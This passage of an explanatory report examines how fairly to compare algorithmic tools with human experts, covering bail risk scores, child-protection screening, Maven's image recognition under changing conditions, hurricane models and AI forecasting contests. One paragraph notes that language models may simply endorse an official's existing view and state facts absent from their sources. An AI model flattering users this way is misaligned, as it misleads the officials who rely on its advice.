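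Early experiments support the reply. Dawes and colleagues describe a few in which people who were given a formula's answer and could change it did worse than the formula alone. In one, people were told about a rule that was right 70 per cent of the time, then picked which baseball players had won an award. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less.

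But some experts do notice important facts that the formula leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 per cent did better. An agency could find out which of its own officials improve on the algorithm only by recording their overrides and the outcomes. It could also check the successful overrides for facts worth adding to the formula.

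### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Yet they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal unit meet both conditions, and some could detect infections in infants before blood tests did. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

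A bail judge has some valid but weak cues, such as past missed hearings, and even poorer feedback. A defendant who absconds may come back before a different judge, and when a defendant is jailed, the judge can't learn whether release would have been safe. A judge who jails too many people may therefore never find out. Kahneman and Klein expect a formula to do better than a human expert in this kind of setting, because statistics can identify weak cues and a formula applies them consistently.

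Child-protection caseworkers are probably good at some parts of their job and poor at others, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". A screener who asks a caller a good question gets the answer at once, and a home visit soon reveals whether there is food in the kitchen. Caseworkers get much poorer feedback when they predict whether a child will come to harm in the next two years. The agency usually loses track of families it doesn't investigate, and an investigation can itself change what happens to a family. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

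Analysts who warn of war months ahead meet neither condition. Wars are rare, adversaries hide their preparations, and a warning that deters an attack looks afterwards like a false alarm. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, in which experts did no better on long-range questions than untrained newspaper readers. They also cite an older review by James Shanteau, which lists intelligence analysts and court judges among professions that perform poorly, but photo interpreters among those with real expertise. An analyst who counts tanks in an image can often find out later whether the count was right, unlike one who estimates whether the tanks will cross the border.

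A tool will not necessarily do well where experts do poorly, however. Kahneman and Klein argue that an algorithm needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that are unlikely to change, and strategic warning falls short on all three. Bail decisions provide hundreds of thousands of past cases. Weak expert judgment is therefore a good argument for using a formula in a bail court but a poor one in a warning centre, at least for tools that learn from past cases. Language models draw on much broader material and need a separate test.

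### COMPAS against people with no training

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made the most widely cited challenge to risk scores in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They recruited people online to predict which of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, had been arrested again within two years. The defendants' COMPAS scores and later arrests were on record. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which covered age, sex, current charge and criminal history but not race. Twenty people judged each defendant.

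COMPAS predicted correctly for 65.2 per cent of the defendants. The majority vote of each group of 20 participants was correct for 67.0 per cent, and individual participants averaged about 62 per cent. A formula that Dressel and Farid built using only age and the number of past convictions did about as well as COMPAS. Both the groups and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the groups flagged 37 per cent of black defendants and 27 per cent of white ones, compared with 40 and 25 per cent for COMPAS.

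Dressel and Farid's experiment showed that a commercial score had little or no advantage over untrained people on this task. The group vote beat the score by under two points, a lead small enough to be chance, and the average individual did slightly worse than the score. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in citing the experiment as a case of non-experts outperforming AI.

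The task was unusually favorable to the participants, though. They learned after every answer whether they had been right, feedback that a bail judge lacks. They saw only a few relevant facts, so they had little to distract them. Nearly half of the defendants had been arrested again, so an initial guess of "about half" was close to the true rate.

Lin, Jung and colleagues changed these conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). When they repeated the original set-up, they got almost the same result. But algorithms did better than people in three other datasets, and the gap grew when participants received no feedback. Algorithms also did better when both they and people were given more risk factors. In some conditions, the algorithm was right nearly 90 per cent of the time and people about 60 per cent.

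That last comparison needs care because a tool can achieve high accuracy just by reflecting a low base rate. If only one defendant in ten is later arrested for a violent crime, a rule that always predicts no arrest is 90 per cent accurate but useless. Participants without feedback were at a disadvantage because they had no easy way to learn the base rate, but a judge with years on the bench may have a better sense of it. Both studies used lay people, so neither settles how COMPAS compares with judges.

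### A ceiling on prediction

COMPAS, the crowd and the two-fact formula may have scored alike because the available facts did not allow much better predictions. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), tested how much such scores could improve with better data and methods. It used a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth, many of them born to unmarried parents. The organisers released 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and "grit", and whether the family had experienced material hardship, eviction, a layoff or job training. Many of the 160 teams that submitted predictions used machine learning.

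The organisers scored each entry on families whose outcomes they had withheld. They used R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the entry's total squared error to the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

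An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) shrinks by about 11 per cent, since √0.8 is 0.89. At an R² of 0.05, it shrinks by less than 3 per cent. A benchmark model with four variables, three about the mother and one from the age-9 data, did almost as well as the best entries. Most teams also went wrong on the same families, which suggests that the choice of algorithm was not what limited accuracy.

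The result undermines the common sales argument that a tool must be accurate because it draws on thousands of data points. It does not show that caseworkers predict better, since nobody asked them to make the same predictions. It also does not set a limit on accuracy for every government decision, because the families came from a survey, the sample was small by machine-learning standards, and some outcomes are steadier than a layoff six years ahead. A model might do much better over six weeks, or with data that the survey never collected. But when an agency's tool reaches a similar limit, the agency has good reason to prefer a short formula that staff can check by hand, and to put the money it would have spent on ranking families into helping them.

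### The outcomes that nobody observes

Comparisons in criminal justice face a further problem, because an official's decision determines whose outcomes become known. This problem, called selective labels, also affected the data behind Amsterdam's welfare model. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released fail to return to court. A tool would also release 700, but some of them would be people the judge detained, so no one knows whether they would have returned.

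| Defendants | Number | Failed to return |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool would both release | 600 | 90 |
| Only the judge would release | 100 | 50 |
| Only the tool would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither would release | 200 | Unknown |

The tool's total is 90 plus however many of the 100 people in the third row would have failed if released. It does better than the judge only if that number is below 50. No one observed the number, because the judge jailed all 100, and more data of the same kind would not reveal it. If the 100 resemble the 600 whom both would release, 15 per cent of them would fail, and the tool's total would be 105 against the judge's 140. But the judge may have jailed them because of something missing from the file, such as a plane ticket. If 60 of them would have failed, the tool's total would be 150, which is worse than the judge's.

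The same gap affects the Pennsylvania parole study, which has outcomes only for prisoners whom the board released. If the interviewers had kept the most dangerous prisoners in prison, their ratings would look less useful among those released. The board granted parole in 84.7 per cent of cases, which limits this effect, but the comparison was not entirely fair to the interviewers.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial way round the problem. It studied about 750,000 defendants in New York City, where some judges release far more people than others. Suppose the judge in the example has a more lenient colleague who hears a similar mix of cases, releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and sees 170 fail. Because the colleague released all 800, the researcher knows how each case turned out. The researcher then counts as jailed the 100 with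 the highest risk scores from the tool. If 45 of those 100 had failed, 125 failures remain among the other 700, compared with the stricter judge's 140.

Judged by this method, the researchers' machine-learning model could match the results of stricter judges while jailing fewer additional people. The researchers also found mistakes that could be detected without the method. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed court. In a broader simulation, the model could cut failures by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures.

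Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, use these figures to argue for automating more government decisions, and describe them as effects on crime. In the original study, "crime" mainly means missing a court date, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other offences separately and found reductions in those too.

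The method assumes that lenient and strict judges receive similar cases, which is plausible when the court schedule decides who hears what. It also tests the tool only on defendants whom a lenient judge has released. Anyone that judge jailed stays in jail, so the method can show what happens when a tool jails more people but not when it releases more. The 41.9 per cent figure goes beyond that limit, so it also assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with the same recorded facts. The gains survived when the researchers allowed for a good deal of error in this assumption. But the gains are simulated, and a judge in a real courtroom might ignore the tool's score.

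Ashesh Rambachan reached a more modest estimate from New York bail decisions in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). He tested whether any reasonable preferences, combined with private information, could explain each judge's choices. For at least 20 per cent of judges, none could, which meant they were making systematic mistakes about risk. Other judges may have made mistakes too, but the result suggests that the case for replacing judgement with a formula is stronger for some judges and some types of defendant than for a whole court.

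### Newer tests against professionals

Results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, contrast with those from New York. A court there showed a judge the PSA's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases and withheld it in the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the data to compare the judge's unaided decisions about cash bail with the PSA's recommendations. Following the PSA alone led to worse decisions than the judge made, and so did following a language model. To deal with selective labels, the paper calculated the range of results consistent with the observed data instead of guessing the missing outcomes.

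The two findings can both be right. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on a very large set of New York cases, whereas the PSA's recommendations come from a simple points score and a local table. The table reflects a judgment about how much risk justifies cash bail, so a recommendation can be poor even when the score ranks people well. The Wisconsin evidence also comes from a single county, and the judge there may have been better than average. But it does show that we can't assume a formula will beat a judge at bail just because formulas beat clinicians in older studies.

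In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the model's flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers'. Comparisons with working officials are still scarce. Daish and colleagues also studied parole decisions, but their 48 participants were non-experts recruited online, and the researchers had balanced the "AI" recommendations against the known outcomes. That design suits their question of how explanations of bias affect people's choices, but it cannot show whether a real tool is better than a parole board.

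### What makes a comparison fair

To learn whether the tool or the expert combines facts better, an agency should give both the same information. Dawes and colleagues point out that unequal information makes some results much more convincing than others. A formula that wins with fewer facts than the expert had, as in Pennsylvania, has clearly done better, but if an expert wins with extra facts, the formula might have won had someone added them. The agency should also test who does better in the job as it exists. In that test, the expert should keep the phone call or the interview, because the tool will not have it. The agency should run both tests and keep their results separate, since they answer different questions.

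The agency must also test the tool and the experts on the same cases, in the proportions that officials see at work. Results from a test set in which half the defendants reoffend are a poor guide to performance in a court where one in ten does. If outcomes are missing for people whom officials jailed or turned away, the agency should report the range of possible results, as in the bail example, or use differences in leniency between officials to estimate the missing outcomes. Leaving those people out would remove the cases on which the tool and the expert disagree.

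When one kind of error is worse than the other, the more accurate option can be the worse choice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children reported to a hotline are in danger. A screener sends investigators to 300 families and finds 80 of the children, which makes 220 needless visits and 20 missed children. A tool sends them to 100 families and finds 50, with 50 needless visits and 50 missed children. The tool is 90 per cent accurate and the screener 76 per cent. But if missing a child is as bad as ten needless visits, the screener's errors are equivalent to 220 + (20 × 10) = 420 needless visits and the tool's to 50 + (50 × 10) = 550. The tool does better only if a missed child counts for less than about 5.7 needless visits. The agency has to decide how many needless visits a missed child counts for before it sees the results. It should also compare the two with the same number of investigations, since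 the tool might find more than 80 children if it could choose 300 families.

Finally, the experts should be the officials who would use the tool, working with their usual files and deadlines. Their average accuracy can hide differences between individuals. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right 74 per cent of the time on average, while a simple ratio of assets to liabilities was right 80 per cent of the time. Dawes reports that 9 of the officers still beat the ratio. Some of them may have been lucky, and only testing them on a second set of firms could show which. The comparison should also include a simple formula such as this ratio, because an agency that tests an expensive AI tool only against its staff may never learn that the formula would have done as well.

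## Testing whether accuracy holds when conditions change

Even a fair comparison between a tool and human experts applies only to conditions like those in which the agency made it. A detector that works over desert may later be needed over snow, and a welfare model built in good economic years may be used in a recession. Such a difference between the cases a tool was trained on and the cases it now handles is called distribution shift. It can greatly reduce the tool's accuracy while its stated confidence stays high, so the official may get no warning.

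### How a model fails without losing confidence

A model learns patterns that help it sort its training cases, including accidental ones. Suppose a developer trains a detector to tell missile launchers from lorries, using desert images in which nearly all the launchers stood on bare ground and nearly all the lorries were on roads. Bare ground does not make a vehicle a launcher, but it predicts the label well in these images, so the model uses it. A much simplified version might start at −2.8 points, add 2 for a long body and 3 for bare ground, then convert the total, s, into the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, using the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−s).

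A launcher on bare ground gets 2 + 3 − 2.8 = 2.2 points, which the formula converts to 90 per cent. That is about right in the desert. The army then moves the detector to farm country, where long lorries park in fields and launchers keep to the roads. A long lorry in a field also gets 2.2 points, so the detector labels it a launcher with 90 per cent confidence. A launcher on a road gets −0.8 points, or 31 per cent, and the detector misses it. The formula does not measure how much a new picture differs from the training pictures, so its percentages do not account for the move.

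Real image models learn their own features and can have hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, so a developer can't simply inspect a model to see which of the patterns it learned from the data are accidental. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook for testers warns that very small changes in the input can sharply change a model's output. Engineers know that an aircraft behaves differently near the speed of sound, but usually no theory predicts where a learned model will start to fail, and the failures may be scattered among ordinary conditions.

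Conditions can change without changing how things look. If launchers become rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags will be wrong even though it works exactly as before, and raising the threshold for a flag will help. If an army starts to carry missiles in ordinary lorries, a picture of an ordinary lorry may now show a missile carrier. Changing the threshold can't fix that, so the developer needs newly labelled examples or a different sensor.

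### Maven in the desert, the Philippines and Ukraine

The best-known accuracy figures for military image recognition date from 2024, when Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven. The system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures in the present tense, although they were two years old when it was published.

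The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures of this kind. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, claims "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* but gives no number. Pierson (2026), the agency's former director for analysis, writes in *Sensing the Threat* that the technology is mature and that analysts distrust it even where it outperforms them, but also gives no error rates. Maven's models have probably improved since 2024, so the old figures are a poor guide to their current accuracy.

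Even as a record of past performance, the figures are hard to interpret. It is unclear whether 60 per cent is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were right. Snow and fog make the work harder for people too, but there is no published figure for analysts in bad conditions. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, told The Wire China that the project's team had struggled to say whether its algorithms were better than people because it had no baseline for human performance.

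The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, because an algorithm can search far more territory than an analyst. If analysts have time to watch 2 per cent of the available video and recognise 84 per cent of the launchers in it, they will find less than 2 per cent of all the launchers. A detector that searches all the video and recognises 60 per cent will find far more, though analysts must then weed out its false alarms. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early days in Somalia. Yet during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

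Manson reports that the models became less accurate when they were used in new places. Much of their early training video came from drones over the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the models failed to recognise tanks, or anything in snow. They also couldn't tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

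The scores rose again after US forces gathered new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the software companies retrain their models. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes overnight retraining. But US forces had to collect the images first, and Kraus says Ukraine began receiving possible targets regularly in May, about three months into the war. A commander who plans to rely on such a tool in the first days of a war needs to know beforehand whether it works where the war will be fought.

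More data does not always solve the problem. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and by 2025 its developers could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still well below what anyone would want. Some boats that run these models have only one camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

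### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

An Air Force test is the clearest public example of a program's confidence staying high when its accuracy fell. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's 2021 account of the test. An experimental program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile using data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down and searched for several missiles at once. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent.

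An analyst who believed that confidence figure would expect about 10 wrong labels in every 100 and get about 75. The error is also hard to correct by discounting the program's confidence. If the analyst had learned from earlier work that the program was slightly overconfident and read 90 per cent as 80, the labels would still look trustworthy.

Simpson gave round numbers from memory for a program that was not in service, and the testers changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so the result doesn't show which change reduced accuracy. It does show that a modest change of viewpoint can be enough to reduce it. Simpson blamed the training data and still wanted the Air Force to pursue the technology. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, cites data dominated by one vantage point as a cause of such failures. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little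 of any other kind, and they can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle the way a car company can photograph pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images made from real ones, but a detector that does well on artificial images still needs to be tested on real ones.

### Opponents who change the conditions on purpose

Average accuracy over a range of natural conditions may overstate how well a military tool will perform against an opponent who has studied it. Snow falls regardless of its effect on a detector, but an enemy can look for the changes that confuse the detector most and make them everywhere. The same problem applies in a milder form to fraud detection, where people learn which claims attract attention.

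Simple camouflage already has a large effect on automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds partly autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Matviyuk considers the technology effective in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open, and leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. His account is a practitioner's estimate rather than a controlled test, but it suggests that the same tool could deserve much more trust in one phase of a war than in another.

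Whether accuracy holds also depends on how fine a distinction the model must make. Pierson points out that an intelligence analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian models. The finer distinction depends on small features that an army can alter, and a model trained on a fixed set of images can quickly go out of date. Secrecy rules slow retraining because they often keep developers from seeing the new images they need. Some approval procedures also freeze a model at the version that passed the tests, which protects against untested changes but prevents updates as the enemy adapts.

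Camouflage fools people too, and analysts may have missed many of the targets that Matviyuk's software missed. But an analyst can notice tracks leading to an odd-looking haystack and ask for a picture from another angle, while a detector that only labels what is in the frame will detect nothing there.

### When the thing looked for is rare

A detector's flags can be mostly right in one place and mostly wrong in another, even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The invented drone-video detector from earlier flags 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other vehicles. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of vehicles that are launchers, then the share of its flags that are right is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)). The table applies this formula to 1,000 cases.

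| Base rate | True cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 | 9 | About 50 | 15 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 | 0.9 | About 50 | Under 2 per cent |

An agency can misjudge a tool's accuracy if it tests the tool on a collection with many true cases and then uses it on ordinary ones, where true cases are rarer. This probably explains why Amsterdam's welfare model flagged too many people.

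A tool whose flags are mostly wrong can still help someone who has time to check them. At a base rate of 1 per cent, it narrows 1,000 cases to about 59, including 9 of the 10 true ones. It becomes dangerous when officials act on a flag without checking it.

Warning of attack is the extreme case. If a country suffered one surprise attack in ten years, and a tool with the same error rates assessed the danger every day, the tool would raise about 182 false alarms over those 3,650 days. Any given alarm would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. For an alarm to have an even chance of being real, the tool could raise only about one false alarm every 4,000 days. Even if days were independent of one another, establishing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take about 12,000 days, or 33 years, of testing without a false alarm. Measuring the 90 per cent detection rate would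 also require a good number of past attacks. We should therefore expect false alarms, such as the Soviet one of 1983, even from good warning systems.

A second, independent detector can help a great deal. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one (0.90 / 0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds by 18. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 99. One flag raises them to 18 to 99, and a flag from a second, equally good detector raises them to 324 to 99, a probability of about 77 per cent. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both were trained on the same images, they may well wrongly flag the same lorry, and the second flag will add very little.

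### Weather forecasting, where feedback comes quickly

Weather forecasters have most of what a warning centre lacks. They have decades of detailed records, and they learn within days whether each forecast was right, whatever it predicted. Their forecasts don't change a hurricane's path, and the weather doesn't try to deceive them. If AI can match experts in any field, it should be able to do so in weather forecasting.

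The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's track (its path) and intensity (its wind strength). Its forecasters consult physics-based models (which calculate the weather from equations), blends of several models and, more recently, models that learned from past weather. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model had the most accurate Atlantic track forecasts of 2025, ahead of the official forecast in nearly every forecast period. A corrected blend of physics-based models came third.

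The official review is more restrained. The National Hurricane Center (2026) found that its forecasts beat most models, though DeepMind's model was slightly better at short range. In its slides, NOAA, the center's parent agency, rates DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones. That was a high standard to match, because the official five-day error for Melissa was about half the recent average. The National Weather Service still advises the public to follow the official forecast because, it says, that forecast is more skilful than any single model over many storms. The 2025 track results count against that claim, though it may hold over a longer period.

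The ranking is different for intensity forecasts. Storms that strengthened very fast made official Atlantic intensity forecasts less accurate in 2025, according to CIRA, a weather research institute in Colorado. In 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's intensity forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were about as accurate as the official ones, and a corrected blend of models was more accurate than both (Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026)). The season had almost three months left, so the final ranking may differ.

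These results show that a learned model can equal a leading group of experts at a demanding task. The forecasters see many models' output before they issue a forecast, so the results don't measure how well they would do without models.

Extreme weather is a harder test because a model that learned from past weather has few or no examples of events beyond the record, whereas the equations in a physics-based model still apply. The evidence from individual storms is mixed. DeepMind did very well on the track of Melissa, a hurricane in Category 5, the strongest class. But Bloomberg's *AI Lost Out to Traditional Models in Forecasting NYC's Blizzard* (2026) describes the opposite result before New York's biggest snowstorm in a decade, in February 2026. One long-running American physics-based model consistently predicted a major storm, while the AI models were less certain. Many forecasters hesitated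 to follow the older model because it had a doubtful record and was alone in its forecast.

The blizzard illustrates why a model's average accuracy over a season is not enough, since a city may care more about the forecast for that one weekend than about small improvements on a hundred ordinary days. But a single storm can't establish which type of model is better at extremes, and this one was the biggest in a decade, not a record.

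### How to test for a shift

Developers often set aside a random tenth of their data for testing. With video, this can put one frame in the training set and the next, almost identical, in the test set, so the test measures little more than memorisation. It is better to hold out everything from one place, period or condition. A developer with images from five regions can train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat this with each of the other regions held out. A county can test a child-protection score on data from a later year than any in the training data, or from a neighbouring county. The results will usually look worse than those from a random split, but they are closer to how the tool will perform in new conditions.

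The agency should then report the results for each condition. In this invented example, a detector labels 10,000 images.

| Condition | Images | Average stated confidence | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 8,000 | 87 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Forest | 1,500 | 80 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Snow | 500 | 78 per cent | 28 per cent |
| All | 10,000 | 85.5 per cent | 85.5 per cent |

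The detector is too cautious in the desert and far too confident in snow, but it looks perfectly calibrated overall because there are so many desert images that the two errors cancel out. A commander in a northern winter needs the third row and could easily be misled by the last. Calibration, like accuracy, therefore has to be checked within each condition.

Results from small groups are less reliable. With 500 separate snow scenes, chance alone could move the 28 per cent by about 4 points either way. With 50 scenes, it could move by about 12, and if there are dozens of small groups, one will probably look very bad by chance. Frames from the same video count as roughly one scene, however many there are. When a group is too small to measure, the table should list its result as "unknown", and an official working in that condition should treat the reliability of the tool's stated confidence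 as unknown too.

Even a thorough table covers only the conditions someone thought to include. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends describing average and worst-case performance separately, and says the two may need different methods. A planned set of trials can estimate the average, but to find the worst case, testers have to search, using each failure to choose the next trial, as an enemy would. Standard trial designs also rely on performance between two tested conditions falling between the two results, which is often untrue of learned models.

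Testing must continue after the tool enters service. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps, the army unit that helped develop Maven, noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The corps ran a development and testing cycle every 90 days. In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, the corps' deputy commander, who gave Maven a "C" in 2024, says that staff stand over an analyst as the system labels an object a tank and the analyst confirms the label.

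Regular checks of this kind are rare and valuable, but they may overstate the tool's accuracy. An analyst who has already seen the label "tank" may be more likely to see one, and the check may miss objects that the system never labelled. A sounder check would have analysts label a random sample of images before seeing the system's answers, and would settle disagreements with better evidence, such as a closer photograph or a report from the ground.

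## Testing language models as advisers

A language model can read the parts of a file that a risk score has no fields for, such as the hospital letter that explains a missed hearing or the news report that a former army building is now a school. This weakens the old argument that experts know things a formula leaves out, but only for facts that someone has written down and given to the model. A caseworker on a home visit can still notice things that no document records.

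But a language model can make errors that a points score can't. It can state facts that appear in none of the documents it has processed. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025), some models asked to choose between foreign-policy options answered with options that were not on the list. A model's answer may also change with the wording of the question. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model asked for a second opinion may therefore support whatever view the official has already expressed.

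*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 legal and financial questions that 182 professionals had written, using a detailed marking scheme for each question. On the hardest questions, the best scores were 0.37 out of 1 for law and 0.39 for finance. Newer models did better than older ones in the study, so today's would probably score higher. The marking schemes describe an ideal answer, so a score of 0.37 does not mean that a model did worse than a typical lawyer would. The models sometimes reached correct conclusions through incomplete or unclear reasoning, which can make even a correct answer hard to defend when an official must later explain the decision to a court.

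### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests offer the cleanest comparison between language models and human experts because the events haven't happened yet, so neither side can have seen the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25.

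The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from data series such as share prices and interest rates, and takes "market" questions from public forecasting platforms. These include prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as an estimate of an event's probability.

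Superforecasters used to have a clear lead over language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. The square roots of these scores give typical misses of about 28 and 32 percentage points. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the gap in Brier scores was 0.017 earlier in 2026, or about a year of AI progress.

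The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

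Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people who rarely updated their answers and worked mostly alone, although research has found that teams do better. The newest models have answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices included with its questions.

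The copying problem seems to affect both people and AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none reliably beat it, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement by either people or machines. People can sometimes beat a market, though. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that superforecasters had a better score than the betting site Polymarket on 16 races (0.086 against 0.101), with one race still undecided. But races in the same election tend to swing together, so the 16 races amount to far fewer independent tests. No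 AI system took part in the comparison.

A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus pits current professionals against current AI systems ("bots"), which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale. A gap that small could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, so the large lead that Good Judgment still cites has disappeared. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so an agency that buys an ordinary bot can't assume it will match the best ones.

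AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The contests show that the best AI systems now match the best human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers, and probably beat them when the answer depends on a data series. Superforecasters are also a higher standard than most agencies' analysts, since political experts forecast poorly in Tetlock's study. An analyst with secret information might still beat both the AI systems and the superforecasters, but the agency would have to show this by scoring its analysts' forecasts, ideally against those of a model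 cleared to read the same information.

Officials often need to know what will happen if they act. A commander may ask how likely an adversary is to retaliate for a strike on an airfield, and a minister may ask whether a new rule would reduce fraud. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The specialists Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

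Answers to conditional questions can also mislead officials choosing a policy. Suppose a government strikes only when it already sees strong signs that war is coming. War will then follow strikes more often than it follows restraint, even if the strikes change nothing. A model could correctly forecast that war is likely if the government strikes, and an official could wrongly conclude that the strike would cause the war. Alexander suggests asking for forecasts under many combinations of background conditions, so that the forecasts being compared differ only in the decision, but no published study shows how well this works.

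### Advice in international crises

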